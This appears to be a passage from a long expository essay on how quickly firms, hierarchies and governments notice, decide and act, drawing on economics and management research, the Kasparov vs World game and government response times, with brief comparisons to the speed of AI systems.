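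Hammer suggests asking whether a manager's signature on a purchase request is a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500. At one manufacturer, small purchases made up about 35 percent of orders, and processing an order often cost more than the goods. The company let its units buy directly from approved suppliers with a bank card, and compared the bank's records with its own accounts at the end of each month. Checking afterward causes no delay, but it suits only mistakes that are minor or can be undone, unlike the sale of faulty heaters.

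Ford's clerks used to match 14 items of data across orders, delivery records and invoices before they could pay a supplier, and they spent most of their time on mismatches. Ford made the check part of receiving goods, so a clerk at the loading dock accepts a delivery only if it matches an order in the database, and the computer then prepares the payment.

Software can't easily replace responsibility and agreement. A director can take responsibility for a decision after four minutes of reading, but the file may wait days before the director opens it. Agreement takes longer, because people have to talk and make concessions. A firm that skips this step decides sooner but may not act sooner, because a factory manager who wasn't consulted can delay a new production line by finding reasons it isn't ready.

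Approval chains also give more people a chance to object. Mutual Benefit Life processed insurance applications faster by giving each one to a single case manager instead of passing it among up to 19 people, any of whom might have noticed a problem.

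## Why can't a larger organization simply think faster?

A company that decides too slowly can hire more people, which greatly speeds up some kinds of work. If the heater company from the first section has 1,000 complaint files and doubles the number of engineers reading them, the reading takes half as long. This is parallel work, because the engineers can divide the files and read at the same time. Finding out why the heaters overheat is serial work, because each step starts from the result of the one before. An engineer forms a suspicion, checks it against the files, drops it and forms a better one. A second engineer cannot begin the fifth step until the first has finished the fourth.

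### What extra workers can speed up

Suppose the investigation takes 50 working days, 40 for reading files and ten for the chief engineer's diagnosis. If the company puts 100 times as many people on the files, the reading takes only 0.4 days, but the diagnosis still takes ten. The total falls to 10.4 days, so the company gets its answer less than five times as fast.

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula now bears his name:

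speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the company can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. In the example p is 0.8 and s is 100:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8

Ten times as many readers would give a speed-up of 3.6. An unlimited number would give only 5, because diagnosis would still take ten days.

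Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger jobs, and the same is true of bigger firms. If the company keeps its hundredfold staff reading for the full 40 days and then spends the same ten days on diagnosis, it does about 80 times as much work in the original 50 days. But it still can't answer any single question more than five times as fast.

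If everyone at the company, including the chief engineer, thought 100 times faster, the reading and the diagnosis would both take less time, and the 50 days would become half a day. A heater that has to run for a week before it fails would still have to run for a week. Hiring speeds up only the thinking that can be divided among people. AI systems could gain speed both by adding workers and by thinking faster, while corporations have mostly been able only to add workers.

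### When more people make a project later

Adding people can also slow work down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, added programmers to a project that was behind schedule and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In 1975 he stated the general rule, now called Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

One reason is that newcomers have to learn the project from the people already doing the work. Say five programmers have 60 person-days of work left, so they will finish in 12 days. Their manager adds five more, who produce nothing for the first ten days and take up half of the original team's time. After ten days the team has done 25 person-days of work instead of 50. All ten people then need 3.5 days to do the remaining 35, so the project finishes a day and a half later than it would have without the new staff.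 With 100 person-days left at the start, the larger team would finish in 17.5 days instead of 20. On these numbers, adding staff speeds up the project only if it would otherwise take more than 15 more days. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called it an oversimplification, and adding people early is one of the standard exceptions.

The other reason is communication. In a group of n people, the number of possible pairs is:

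n(n − 1) ÷ 2

In a group of n people, each person can pair with n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs when each is counted once. Five people make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair needed half an hour a week to stay coordinated, each member of a ten-person team would spend 4.5 hours a week on it. With a 40-hour week, the group's total time for other work would peak at about 40 people, who would each spend about half their time coordinating. That total would fall to zero at 81 people.

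No real firm of 81 people works like this, because most pairs have no reason to talk. Cleaners in a large hotel can each take a floor. A software company can divide a program into ten parts, give each to a team of ten, and have one member of each team deal with the other teams. That leaves 495 pairs who need to talk instead of 4,950. The saving depends on dividing the program in the right places. If two parts affect each other closely and their teams seldom speak, each team will build on wrong assumptions about the other's work, and joining the parts will use up the time the company saved.

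### How quickly can a hierarchy combine reports?

Hierarchies also spare people from talking to everyone. Each manager condenses what several people know into one report, until someone at the top has a single answer. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, the economist Roy Radner (1993) works out how fast this can go, treating managers as information processors of limited capacity. He measures an organization by how many managers it employs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

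The task is to reduce N items to one result. It must be a task that managers can do in any order and in any grouping, such as adding up sales figures or finding the best of many proposals by comparing two at a time. In one step a manager can take in one item, which may be a raw figure or another manager's result. Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, illustrates the fastest arrangement with 40 items and eight managers:

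1. Each manager takes five items and combines them, which uses five steps and leaves eight results.
2. Four of the managers each take in a colleague's result, which leaves four.
3. Two of those four do the same, which leaves two.
4. One manager takes in the last colleague's result and has the answer.

That makes eight steps, against 40 for a manager working alone. With P managers, the reading takes N ÷ P steps and the combining takes as many steps as it takes to halve P down to one, a number that mathematicians write as log2 P. The delay is therefore:

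N ÷ P + log2 P

As Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, note, this is exact when P is a power of 2 and divides N evenly. Otherwise the reading ends with some items left over, and the managers have to fold these in with their results. If r is the remainder when N is divided by P, the exact delay is N ÷ P rounded down, plus log2 (P + r) rounded up. For 1,000 complaint files, at 20 minutes a step, this gives:

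| Managers | Reading steps | Combining steps | Total steps | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 333 hours |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 35 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 hours 40 minutes |

The first ten managers make the work almost ten times faster. Going from 100 to 500 saves only two hours, and adding another 500 saves no time. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1996) point out that the delay grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items, however many managers a firm employs. In 1934 the economist Nicholas Kaldor had argued that a firm's size is limited because every coordinating decision must "pass through a single brain". In Van Zandt and Radner's model, the delay comes instead from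 the chain of steps needed to condense the information, so it occurs even if the person at the top is not overloaded.

Logarithms grow slowly, though, so a company with a million managers would need only 21 steps, or seven hours, to combine a million files. Real firms take weeks over much smaller questions, so the minimum time needed to combine reports cannot explain most of their delay. Some of the rest comes from queues and calendars, which the previous section described, and some from the shape of the hierarchy.

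Radner's hierarchy looks odd because everyone, including the person at the top, starts by reading raw files. The person at the top then reads a report from one subordinate at each level below. Most firms would sooner have subordinates read all the files and report directly to one director. Schulte and Grüner give the delay for this flat arrangement as N ÷ (P − 1) + P − 1, for N files and P people. With 100 subordinates and 1,000 files, reading the files takes ten steps and reading the reports takes the director another 100, for a total of 110. Radner's arrangement takes 17 steps with one person fewer. The flat firm is fastest with about 32 subordinates, when it takes roughly 63 steps. Each additional subordinate slows it down, even without training or meetings, because the director has another report to read.

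### Mistakes, old news and hard cases

Cukrowski notes that these numbers are based on the assumptions that messages take no time, nobody makes errors, and a new batch of data arrives only after the managers have finished the last one. Economists have since relaxed each assumption.

The time that messages take matters most for large staffs. Suppose that writing and absorbing a report takes three times as long as reading a raw file. A hundred managers then need about 31 steps for the 1,000 files, with ten for reading and 21 for combining. A thousand managers also need about 31, with one for reading and 30 for combining. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont weigh the time spent communicating against the gains from specialization. People who see many files of one kind get faster at them, which favors dividing the work finely, but each division creates more reports to write and read. A firm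 that keeps hiring specialists can therefore handle more cases while taking longer to combine what they know.

Schulte and Grüner modeled errors by letting each manager pick the worse of two options with a fixed probability. Radner's fast hierarchy chose the best option more often than either of the two more regular hierarchies they tested, and adding levels to it improved both speed and quality. This is because the best option has to survive fewer comparisons in a deep hierarchy. Suppose there are 1,024 proposals and managers err once in a hundred comparisons. A manager working alone will end up with the best proposal only about 10 percent of the time, because it usually has to win hundreds of comparisons. With 512 managers, it has to win just ten, and it does so about 90 percent of the time. The model exaggerates the benefit somewhat, since its managers confuse a superb proposal with a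 terrible one as easily as with a close rival.

Approval chains face another kind of error, because they decide whether to accept each project on its own merits. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing this in 1986. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a second person also approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one person rejects gets a second chance with another. As Schulte and Grüner summarize the result, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. If each person approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, the two systems compare like this:

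| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person decides | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |

Sah and Stiglitz modeled errors but not delay. In practice, a hierarchy usually adds delay unless both approvers read the proposal at the same time. If they do, the firm pays the second approver to read some proposals that the first would have rejected. Careful organizations are therefore slow partly because they are saving staff time, and a firm with plenty of cheap reviewers could avoid that part of the delay.

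Dropping the assumption of a single batch of data has a larger effect, because information goes out of date while managers are combining it. Suppose a sales figure loses a tenth of its remaining predictive value every day. If each of the 11 steps in the fastest hierarchy takes a day, the total that reaches the top has kept only 31 percent of its value. If each step takes 20 minutes, it has kept nearly all of it. In Van Zandt and Radner's model, new data arrive and new decisions fall due in every period, so a manager who spends time on a subordinate's report has less time for current data. When conditions change quickly, the manager may do better to read today's data than a summary of the past five days. In one of their examples, it is best for one manager to make each decision alone, even though extra managers cost nothing.

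Delay is also harder to define in these models. Van Zandt (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations*, notes that such an organization has no single delay, because each decision draws on data of several ages. A chief executive may know this morning's share price, last week's sales and last quarter's costs. The decision latency defined in the first section still applies to a single matter, such as a safety complaint, but an organization can be up to date on some kinds of information and months behind on others.

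According to Van Zandt and Radner, a big firm can escape these problems by dividing itself into units that each act like a small firm only if the units coordinate through markets, as independent firms do. If a headquarters steers them, its costs and delays return. It is less certain whether size is a handicap overall. In a later version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) find that larger organizations benefit from spreading different risks and from sharing information and its costs, but that slow processing crowds out recent information. Larger organizations did better or worse than smaller ones depending on the statistical assumptions. The paper modeled only one kind of problem, predicting a total such as the combined demand of many sales offices.

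Organizations can save time by sending up only the problems that need to go there. In Luis Garicano's model of firms, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare, hard ones to a smaller number of experts. If the heater company's engineers can settle nine complaints in ten, they close those within the hour, and only the tenth waits for the chief engineer. This speeds up the average complaint, but an unforeseen event, such as a new danger, still has to wait for the experts. The firm's average speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will react to something unexpected.

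The economist Patacconi examines how coordination and delay should shape a hierarchy, and finds that in one case greater urgency calls for a flatter hierarchy in which each manager supervises more people. This fits the common advice to remove layers of management when speed matters, but the director of the flat firm above needed 100 steps to read 100 reports. Fewer layers mean fewer handovers but more reports for each manager, so whether a flatter hierarchy is faster depends on how long each handover and each report takes.

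### Kasparov against 50,000 people

In chess, where everyone can see the position and the result is clear, a large group can try to think together about one hard problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part as the World Team, which voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. As mentioned in the first section, Arbital cites the game as evidence that crowds do not outthink their best member.

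The crowd played far better than its average member could have. On the tenth move it surprised Kasparov with an idea nobody had tried in a recorded game. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion and one of four young analysts advising the voters, had found it and argued for it until 53 percent agreed. Kasparov later said he had never put so much effort into a game.

A large group can find good ideas because more people are looking. Suppose people's suggestions score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten suggestions will score about 131 on average, the best of a hundred about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that people think independently and that the group can tell which suggestion is best.

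The World Team had trouble telling which move was best. Krush kept a running record of the team's analysis, stronger players sent her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Thousands of people were in effect thinking through one person, much as Kaldor had predicted for firms. Computer analysis later showed that the position was still a draw when the game was nearly over. On the 54th move Krush recommended a losing move, and the voters chose it, although another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended one that would have kept the draw. Four moves later an email mix-up delayed her advice, and a weaker move won the vote by 49 percent to 44.

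One game can't show how groups perform in general. Kasparov was the strongest opponent the World could have faced, so a narrow loss may be a good result. He read the team's public discussion during the game and sometimes consulted two other players, while the team used chess computers. Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of online voters in 1996, which suggests that the analysts and discussion forum helped in 1999, but the opponent and voters were different.

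The game was also played slowly. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. The World had 36, with 12 for the analysts to write their advice, 18 for the voters to discuss it and vote, and six for the organizers to check the votes. At an ordinary tournament pace of a few minutes a move, Kasparov could still have played, but the World could hardly have held a vote.

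## Do firms that decide faster perform better?

In the mid-1980s, two microcomputer makers of similar size each had to decide whether to change strategy. In six weeks, the one with 150 employees made that decision, chose a new product, scheduled three product releases and drew up a new budget. The other, with 192 employees, took 18 months to settle on a direction and had still not changed its budget when the study ended. Managers at the two firms presumably read and talked at much the same speed, so most of the 18 months must have come from how the second firm made its decision. Management researchers have since studied whether faster firms also perform better.

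### Eight computer makers

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied these two firms and six others in the same industry. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each firm's top team, asked mainly for events and dates, and built a timeline of one or two major decisions per firm. They measured the time from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the team's commitment to act. Unlike decision latency as defined in the first section, this measure excludes any time before the team took up the matter.

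| Firm (invented name) | Decision | Months | Options considered | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zap | Form an alliance or go public | 3 | 4 | Sales up 50%, went public |
| Forefront | Develop a new product | 2 | 3 | Sales tripled, went public |
| Promise | Change strategy | 4 | 3 | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Triumph | Change strategy; choose next product | 1.5 each | 4 and 2 | Sales up 50%, broke even |
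| Omicron | Change strategy; choose the new one | 12 and 6 | 2 each | New chief executive, sales up 50%, profitable |
| Neutron | Form an alliance | 12 | 2 | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | Develop an IBM-compatible product | 12 | 2 | Sales down 1%, profitable |
| Presidential | Develop a new product | 18 | 2 | Sales down 30%, still losing money |

Eisenhardt reports average decision times of 2.8 months for the first four firms and 14 months for the last four. The durations in the table average 2.4 and 12 months per decision, but by either measure the fast firms took about a fifth as long as the slow ones.

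The fast teams in this study gathered more information and weighed more options than the slow teams, although earlier writers had assumed that executives save time by doing less of both and consulting fewer people. The fast teams checked current figures such as orders, cash and engineering schedules daily or weekly, so they already knew most of the background when a decision came up. The slow teams paid less attention to current figures, and one of them spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

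The fast teams also compared their options in parallel. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while it arranged bank credit and prepared to sell shares, and when its preferred partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential spent nine months on a single product and, when that plan collapsed, another five months looking for a replacement.

Neither conflict within a team nor the concentration of power predicted how fast it decided. Alpha's autocratic chief executive worked alone for most of a year on an option that his colleagues then rejected. The fast teams tried to reach agreement, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the relevant vice president. Executives at Presidential waited for everyone to agree, which took a year and happened only because several opponents left the firm.

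Eisenhardt thinks much of the delay came from anxiety, since people put off large decisions when they can't tell how things will turn out. Every fast team had an experienced adviser the chief executive could turn to, while three of the four slow teams had none. People cause this kind of delay, but it has little to do with how fast they read, type or talk.

The evidence on performance is weaker than the evidence on how the teams worked. Eisenhardt measured performance using chief executives' ratings of their own firms and of competitors, along with sales and profit figures from before and after the study. She calls the link between speed and performance "tenuous" because so much else affects a firm's results. Promise's 500 percent growth, for example, started from sales of about $1 million, and Alpha became profitable despite deciding slowly. Eisenhardt also derived her propositions from these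 eight firms, so the same firms can't be used to test them.

Omicron comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its executives blamed its troubles on their chief executive's slow decisions. After the company replaced him, decisions came faster and sales rose, but the new chief executive also made other changes, so nobody can tell how much speed contributed.

### Larger samples

Judge and Miller tested some of these ideas in 1991 and found that firms that considered many options at once decided faster in every kind of industry. Faster firms performed better only in industries where conditions changed rapidly. This seriously limits Eisenhardt's result, because she had picked the microcomputer industry as an extreme case.

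Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that made strategic decisions quickly had higher growth and profit afterwards. The data also fitted a model in which business conditions and the firm's structure affect decision speed, which affects performance. Because the performance came after the decisions, the study gives better evidence about cause and effect than a single survey would.

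The study's weakness is how it measured speed. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a field experiment with hypothetical choices. An executive who answers a hypothetical question quickly may well be decisive by temperament, but the answer does not have to pass through a committee or wait for a lawyer. If organizations spend their decision time where the earlier sections suggest, a test like this misses much of it.

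*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined 239 estimates from 127 studies. The average link with firm performance was 0.21 for the speed of making decisions, 0.22 for the speed of carrying them out and 0.10 for the speed of responding to rivals. If these are correlations, as such figures usually are, differences in decision speed account for about 4 percent of the differences in performance (0.21 squared). If decision speed and performance also follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 firms that decide faster than the typical firm would perform better than the typical firm, against 43 of every 100 slower firms.

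So the link is positive but modest. Kolev and colleagues also found that the estimates vary with the setting and the research methods. Averaging many studies reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

### Firms that decided too fast

Shepherd and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that speed can do harm. For *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) observed one Internet start-up for 19 months. They argue that a firm's past emphasis on speed can also create the need to act fast, which researchers usually attribute to the market. For example, a start-up that promises its investors quick results has to make its next choices in a hurry, and those choices commit it to further deadlines. The firm in the study eventually went bankrupt. One case can show that such a loop is possible, but not how common it is or whether slower decisions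 would have saved this firm.

In the other study, *Managerial determinants of decision speed in new ventures* (2005), Forbes surveyed 98 Internet start-ups, mainly to learn why some founders decide faster than others. Older founders and those who had started a business before were quicker. In additional, exploratory analyses, the firms that decided faster were more likely to close. Forbes suggested that the prevailing theory, in which speed helps, may hold only in some settings.

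Later papers draw stronger conclusions from Forbes's result than he did. Shepherd and colleagues cite it as evidence that decision speed "damages new-venture success". *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, a 2023 article by Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, cites Forbes and Perlow for the claim that faster decisions can be less accurate. But closure is a poor measure of accuracy, because a founder who decides quickly may also be quick to shut down a venture with no future, while a slower one keeps spending investors' money. Forbes's result is a reason to doubt that speed always helps, but it doesn't establish that fast decisions caused these firms to close.

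### When a quick decision is a good one

*Deciding Fast* looks at individual decisions instead of whole firms, partly because good results can change how a firm decides and partly because many things besides one decision affect a firm's profit. Shepherd and colleagues contacted 236 British firms and received complete answers about one recent strategic decision from 117 of them. The firms had between 50 and 489 employees. At each firm, one senior manager rated how fast the decision was and another rated how good it was, so one person's enthusiasm could not inflate both scores.

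Decision speed on its own did little to explain quality. A statistical model with facts about the firm, its market and its way of deciding explained 25 percent of the variation in quality, and adding speed raised this to 26 percent. Allowing the effect of speed to depend on the market raised it to 38 percent. The market features that mattered were how quickly and unpredictably the market changed and how much room it gave firms to grow.

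| Market | Quality of faster decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Changing fast, room to grow | Clearly better |
| Changing fast, hostile | Worse |
| Stable, room to grow | Possibly a little worse |
| Stable, hostile | No clear difference |

Shepherd and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily a firm can recover from a mistake. A firm in a growing market usually has money and customers to spare, so it can correct a choice that fails. Its rivals have opportunities of their own and less reason to copy it immediately. In a hostile market, one mistake may put a firm out of business, and competitors can see what went wrong and do better. This extends Eisenhardt's result because, if they are right, deciding faster helps firms in a fast-changing industry only when they can also recover from mistakes.

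The explanation is plausible, but the result rests on few firms. If the 117 decisions were split evenly among the four kinds of market, each would have about 29. The same managers rated both the speed of a decision and the market, and they may have remembered the market as hostile because the decision had been difficult.

In the same British data, fast teams were about as thorough as slow ones. Managers' ratings of how thoroughly their team had searched for and analyzed information had almost no correlation with speed (0.01). Thoroughness was linked to better decisions more consistently than speed was. This need not contradict Eisenhardt's finding that fast teams use more information, because the ratings covered things like feasibility studies and hired consultants, while her fast teams relied on daily figures. The result does suggest that firms seldom have to choose between a quick decision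 and a careful one, at least when a quick decision still takes several weeks.

Psychologists find a clearer conflict between speed and accuracy in the laboratory, where people who must answer faster usually make more mistakes. Executives may avoid this conflict because they spend much of their decision time on things other than thinking. Shepherd and colleagues argued in 2023 that top teams can get both speed and quality by working closely together. If everyone has the same information, fewer people feel left out and start to maneuver, and colleagues who talk constantly need less explanation from one another. Donald Hambrick, who introduced the idea of such teams, had warned that they could be slow, and described executives sitting through status reports on unrelated work twice a week.

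The article draws on six interviews and 117 strategic decisions. The earlier study also covered 117 decisions, and three researchers worked on both. If the decisions are the same, the second article is a further analysis of the same firms and is not independent confirmation.

### How quickly rivals answer

The safeguard argument from the first section depends less on how firms decide than on how fast others respond to them. In *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability*, Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues (2019) divide a firm's speed into how fast it recognizes an opportunity or threat, makes a decision and carries it out. These are nearly the same stages that make up response time. They criticize researchers for usually studying one stage at a time. Studies of decisions stop when executives have decided, and studies of competitive responses seldom look at what happened inside the firm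 beforehand.

In one of Eisenhardt's cases, Forefront's sales chief noticed that a major competitor had entered the market and told the chief executive. The executives disagreed about whether to build a new product, extend an old one or do nothing. They held a series of meetings and decided after two months, and the engineers could then start developing the product. Forefront was one of the fastest firms in the study, but a customer would still have waited much longer than two months for its response.

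Research that Dykes and colleagues review suggests that firms that respond quickly to rivals do better, because they can weaken a rival's move or stop the rival from building a position that is hard to attack. Dykes and colleagues attribute Blockbuster's failure partly to its slow response to Netflix. But in the meta-analysis by Kolev and colleagues, the link between response speed and performance was only about half as strong as the link between decision speed and performance. One reason may be that, as Shepherd and colleagues point out, firms that wait learn from the first mover's mistakes.

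Another possible reason is that firms can still respond late to most commercial moves. A competitor's price cut or new product harms a firm for some months, and the firm can then match it or offer something better. Few such moves have a point after which a response is too late. When one does, as in the sale of the faulty heaters in the first section, the damage may fall on customers and barely show in the figures of rival firms. Average profit and growth would therefore understate how much response time matters in those rare cases.

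### Do good firms simply decide faster?

Even a reliable correlation between speed and performance would not show that speed makes firms successful. A firm with plenty of cash, able managers and accurate accounts can probably decide quickly and would probably do well anyway. Easy decisions can also produce the correlation. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the team will choose it quickly and be pleased with it later. Shepherd and colleagues ran a statistical test for hidden causes of this kind and found no sign of them, but such tests are only as good as the outside variables they use.

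Most studies also rely on what executives say about their own decisions. In the British sample, managers rated the speed of their decisions at 5.3 out of 7 on average and the quality at 5.7, both well above the midpoint of 4. The firms may have been good at deciding, or managers may have preferred to talk about decisions that went well, even though the researchers told them that a decision need not have succeeded. Asking two people helps only in part, because both know how the decision turned out and can easily remember a success as decisive. Eisenhardt's timelines are better in this respect because her interviewers asked for dates and compared several people's accounts.

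Surveys leave out firms that have failed, and this can reverse a result. Suppose that 100 firms decide fast and 100 decide slowly. Of the fast firms, 60 grow by 30 percent and 40 go bankrupt. The slow firms all survive and grow by 10 percent. A survey of the survivors would show fast firms growing three times as much as slow ones. But if the bankrupt firms were worth nothing, an investor with equal stakes in every firm would have lost 22 percent on the fast ones and gained 10 percent on the slow ones. Eisenhardt's sample suffers less from this problem because she chose her firms before Neutron went bankrupt. Forbes's finding about closures shows why the problem matters especially for young firms.

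It isn't even clear that a firm has one decision speed. *Pull the Plug or take the Plunge* (2017), a study of how firms pursue several business opportunities at once, found that some firms moved sooner than others at one stage of an opportunity's development and later at another. Eisenhardt examined only one or two decisions per firm and relied on earlier research and her interviews to argue that they were typical. If firms vary as much as the 2017 study suggests, some of those she called fast may have been fast only at the kind of decision she studied.

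### What would a hundredfold difference mean?

In these studies, a fast firm is one that decides in a few months, or one whose managers think it decides sooner than its rivals. Eisenhardt's fast firms took about a fifth as long as the slow ones, and no team in her sample took less than six weeks. An organization a hundred times faster than her fast firms would take about 20 hours to make a decision that took them 2.8 months. Kolev and colleagues measured the link between speed and performance among ordinary firms, so their result doesn't show whether the benefit would keep growing, level off or become a loss at that speed.

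AI's speed would also come from a different source. People at the fast firms thought no faster than anyone else. They saved time by watching current figures, comparing options side by side and refusing to wait for unanimity. An AI system that worked a hundred times faster might save time on the analysis itself, so the warnings about haste don't transfer directly to it. Researchers expect a human team that decides in a day instead of a month to overlook things because it has less time to think. A system that did a month's analysis in a day would skip none of it, but it would still have only a day to find out how customers or competitors reacted.

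Every firm in these studies also faced rivals, customers and courts that moved at human speed. Zap's sales rose quickly, but its competitors could still release a better computer the next year. The researchers measured success by growth, profit or the managers' satisfaction, and did not examine whether a fast firm had done something that others would have stopped with more time.

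## How quickly do governments notice, decide and act?

When rivals cannot stop a harmful firm, a government usually has to. The regulator in the heater example needed ten weeks to notice the sale, decide what to do and remove the heaters from shops. Real governments have taken anywhere from an hour to most of a decade to notice, decide and act.

### Three kinds of lag

Economists separated these stages to learn whether a government can fight a recession before it ends on its own. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman, who distinguished three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effect. Decision latency is the sum of the first two.

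The decision lag depends heavily on who decides. A US spending bill goes through committees, hearings, negotiations and votes before the president can sign it, and many bills take effect only in the next budget year, according to Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy*. To change interest rates, the Federal Reserve needs only one committee to agree. An old estimate by Kareken and Solow, reported second-hand in SciSpace's *Inside lag*, is that the Fed takes about three months to recognize a change in the economy and decide how to respond.

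Governments have a reason to be cautious when they know their actions will take effect late. A Macmillan economics textbook compares a government in this position to a novice ship's pilot who turns the wheel too far because the ship responds slowly, then overcorrects. Similarly, a stimulus that arrives after a recovery has begun can make the next downturn worse.

### How long ordinary decisions take

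The US Government Accountability Office timed the setting of workplace safety standards, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality timed environmental reviews, and the European Court of Auditors timed the awarding of public contracts. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives average times for drug reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

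| Action | Average time | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuing a US workplace safety standard | More than 7 years | 1981–2010 |
| Environmental review of a major US federal project | 4.5 years | 2010–2018 |
| Reviewing a new drug in the US | 33 months, later 19 | 1991 and 2001 |
| Awarding a public contract in the EU | 63 days, later 96 | 2011 and 2021 |

Times varied widely around the averages, from 15 months for the same agency's fastest workplace standard to 19 years for its slowest. Officials and experts told the auditors that the delays came from added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding standard that courts apply when someone challenges a rule. These causes have little to do with how fast officials read or type.

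### Delay on purpose

Much of the delay in passing laws is deliberate. A US bill must pass two chambers whose members answer to different voters, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. Like the second approver in Sah and Stiglitz's model, a veto stops some good proposals along with the bad. Alexander Hamilton accepted this in 1788, arguing that preventing a number of bad laws was worth losing a few good ones.

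Before a US agency can issue most rules, it has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. This lets people who will have to obey the rule point out what officials missed. A court can later strike down a rule the agency can't justify, so officials collect more evidence than they otherwise would.

Public purchasing has a simpler safeguard. In the EU, a public body must usually wait at least ten days between telling bidders who has won a large contract and signing it. This gives losing bidders time to challenge the decision before the contract is signed, after which they may be able to claim only damages.

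All these delays keep existing arrangements in place, including harmful ones. When an agency spends seven years writing a standard for a dangerous chemical, workers keep breathing it during that time.

### Long stillness, then sudden change

These obstacles slow some decisions more than others. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner collected data on yearly changes in US federal spending by program from the 1940s onwards. In a typical year, spending on most programs barely changed and spending on a few changed enormously, while moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict. With colleagues, they found the same pattern in the budgets of other countries. The pattern was weakest in election results, stronger in legislation and strongest in budgets, which face the most obstacles between a new concern and a decision. Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles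 institutional friction.

Suppose a country's need for flood defenses grows each year by 2 percent of the present budget. Reopening the budget takes so much bargaining that nobody tries until the shortfall reaches 20 percent. Spending then stays flat for nine years and jumps by 20 percent in the tenth. Without the bargaining, it would have reached the same level in ten small annual increases.

Legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time, which adds to the effect. A problem may grow for years before a crisis makes them all turn to it at once. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

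Some of this pattern could arise without friction. If half of programs typically change by about 1 percent a year and the other half by about 10 percent, the combined changes will have a sharp peak and long tails even if each program's changes follow a bell curve. This does not obviously explain why the pattern is stronger in budgets than in elections, so friction probably accounts for part of it. If so, a company that a ministry has ignored for nine years may face a severe new law in the tenth.

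### Acting within the hour

Governments can act much faster when someone already has the authority. On September 11, 2001, the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. According to the 9/11 Commission, the national air traffic command center learned at 9:42 that a plane had also hit the Pentagon. Its operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, and it was Sliney's first day in the job. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

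Fifty-six minutes after the first crash on September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered all aircraft over the United States to land. He did so without a vote or a consultation. Permission to shoot down a hijacked airliner had to come from much higher up, and it reached the air defense command at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. Banking supervisors also have powers they can use at once, and in 2023 they closed Silicon Valley Bank the day after a run on its deposits.

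Laws that grant emergency powers settle in advance who may act, on what evidence and for how long. They work best for orders that stop something and that officials can later lift. Airliners began flying again two days after Sliney's order, so even a needless grounding would have lasted only days. Emergency powers help less when a government must build something new, such as a testing system for an unfamiliar disease.

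### What a week cost in the pandemic

In early 2020 governments were slow even to see the problem. People who caught the coronavirus took days to fall ill, get tested and receive a result, so official counts lagged behind the growing epidemic.

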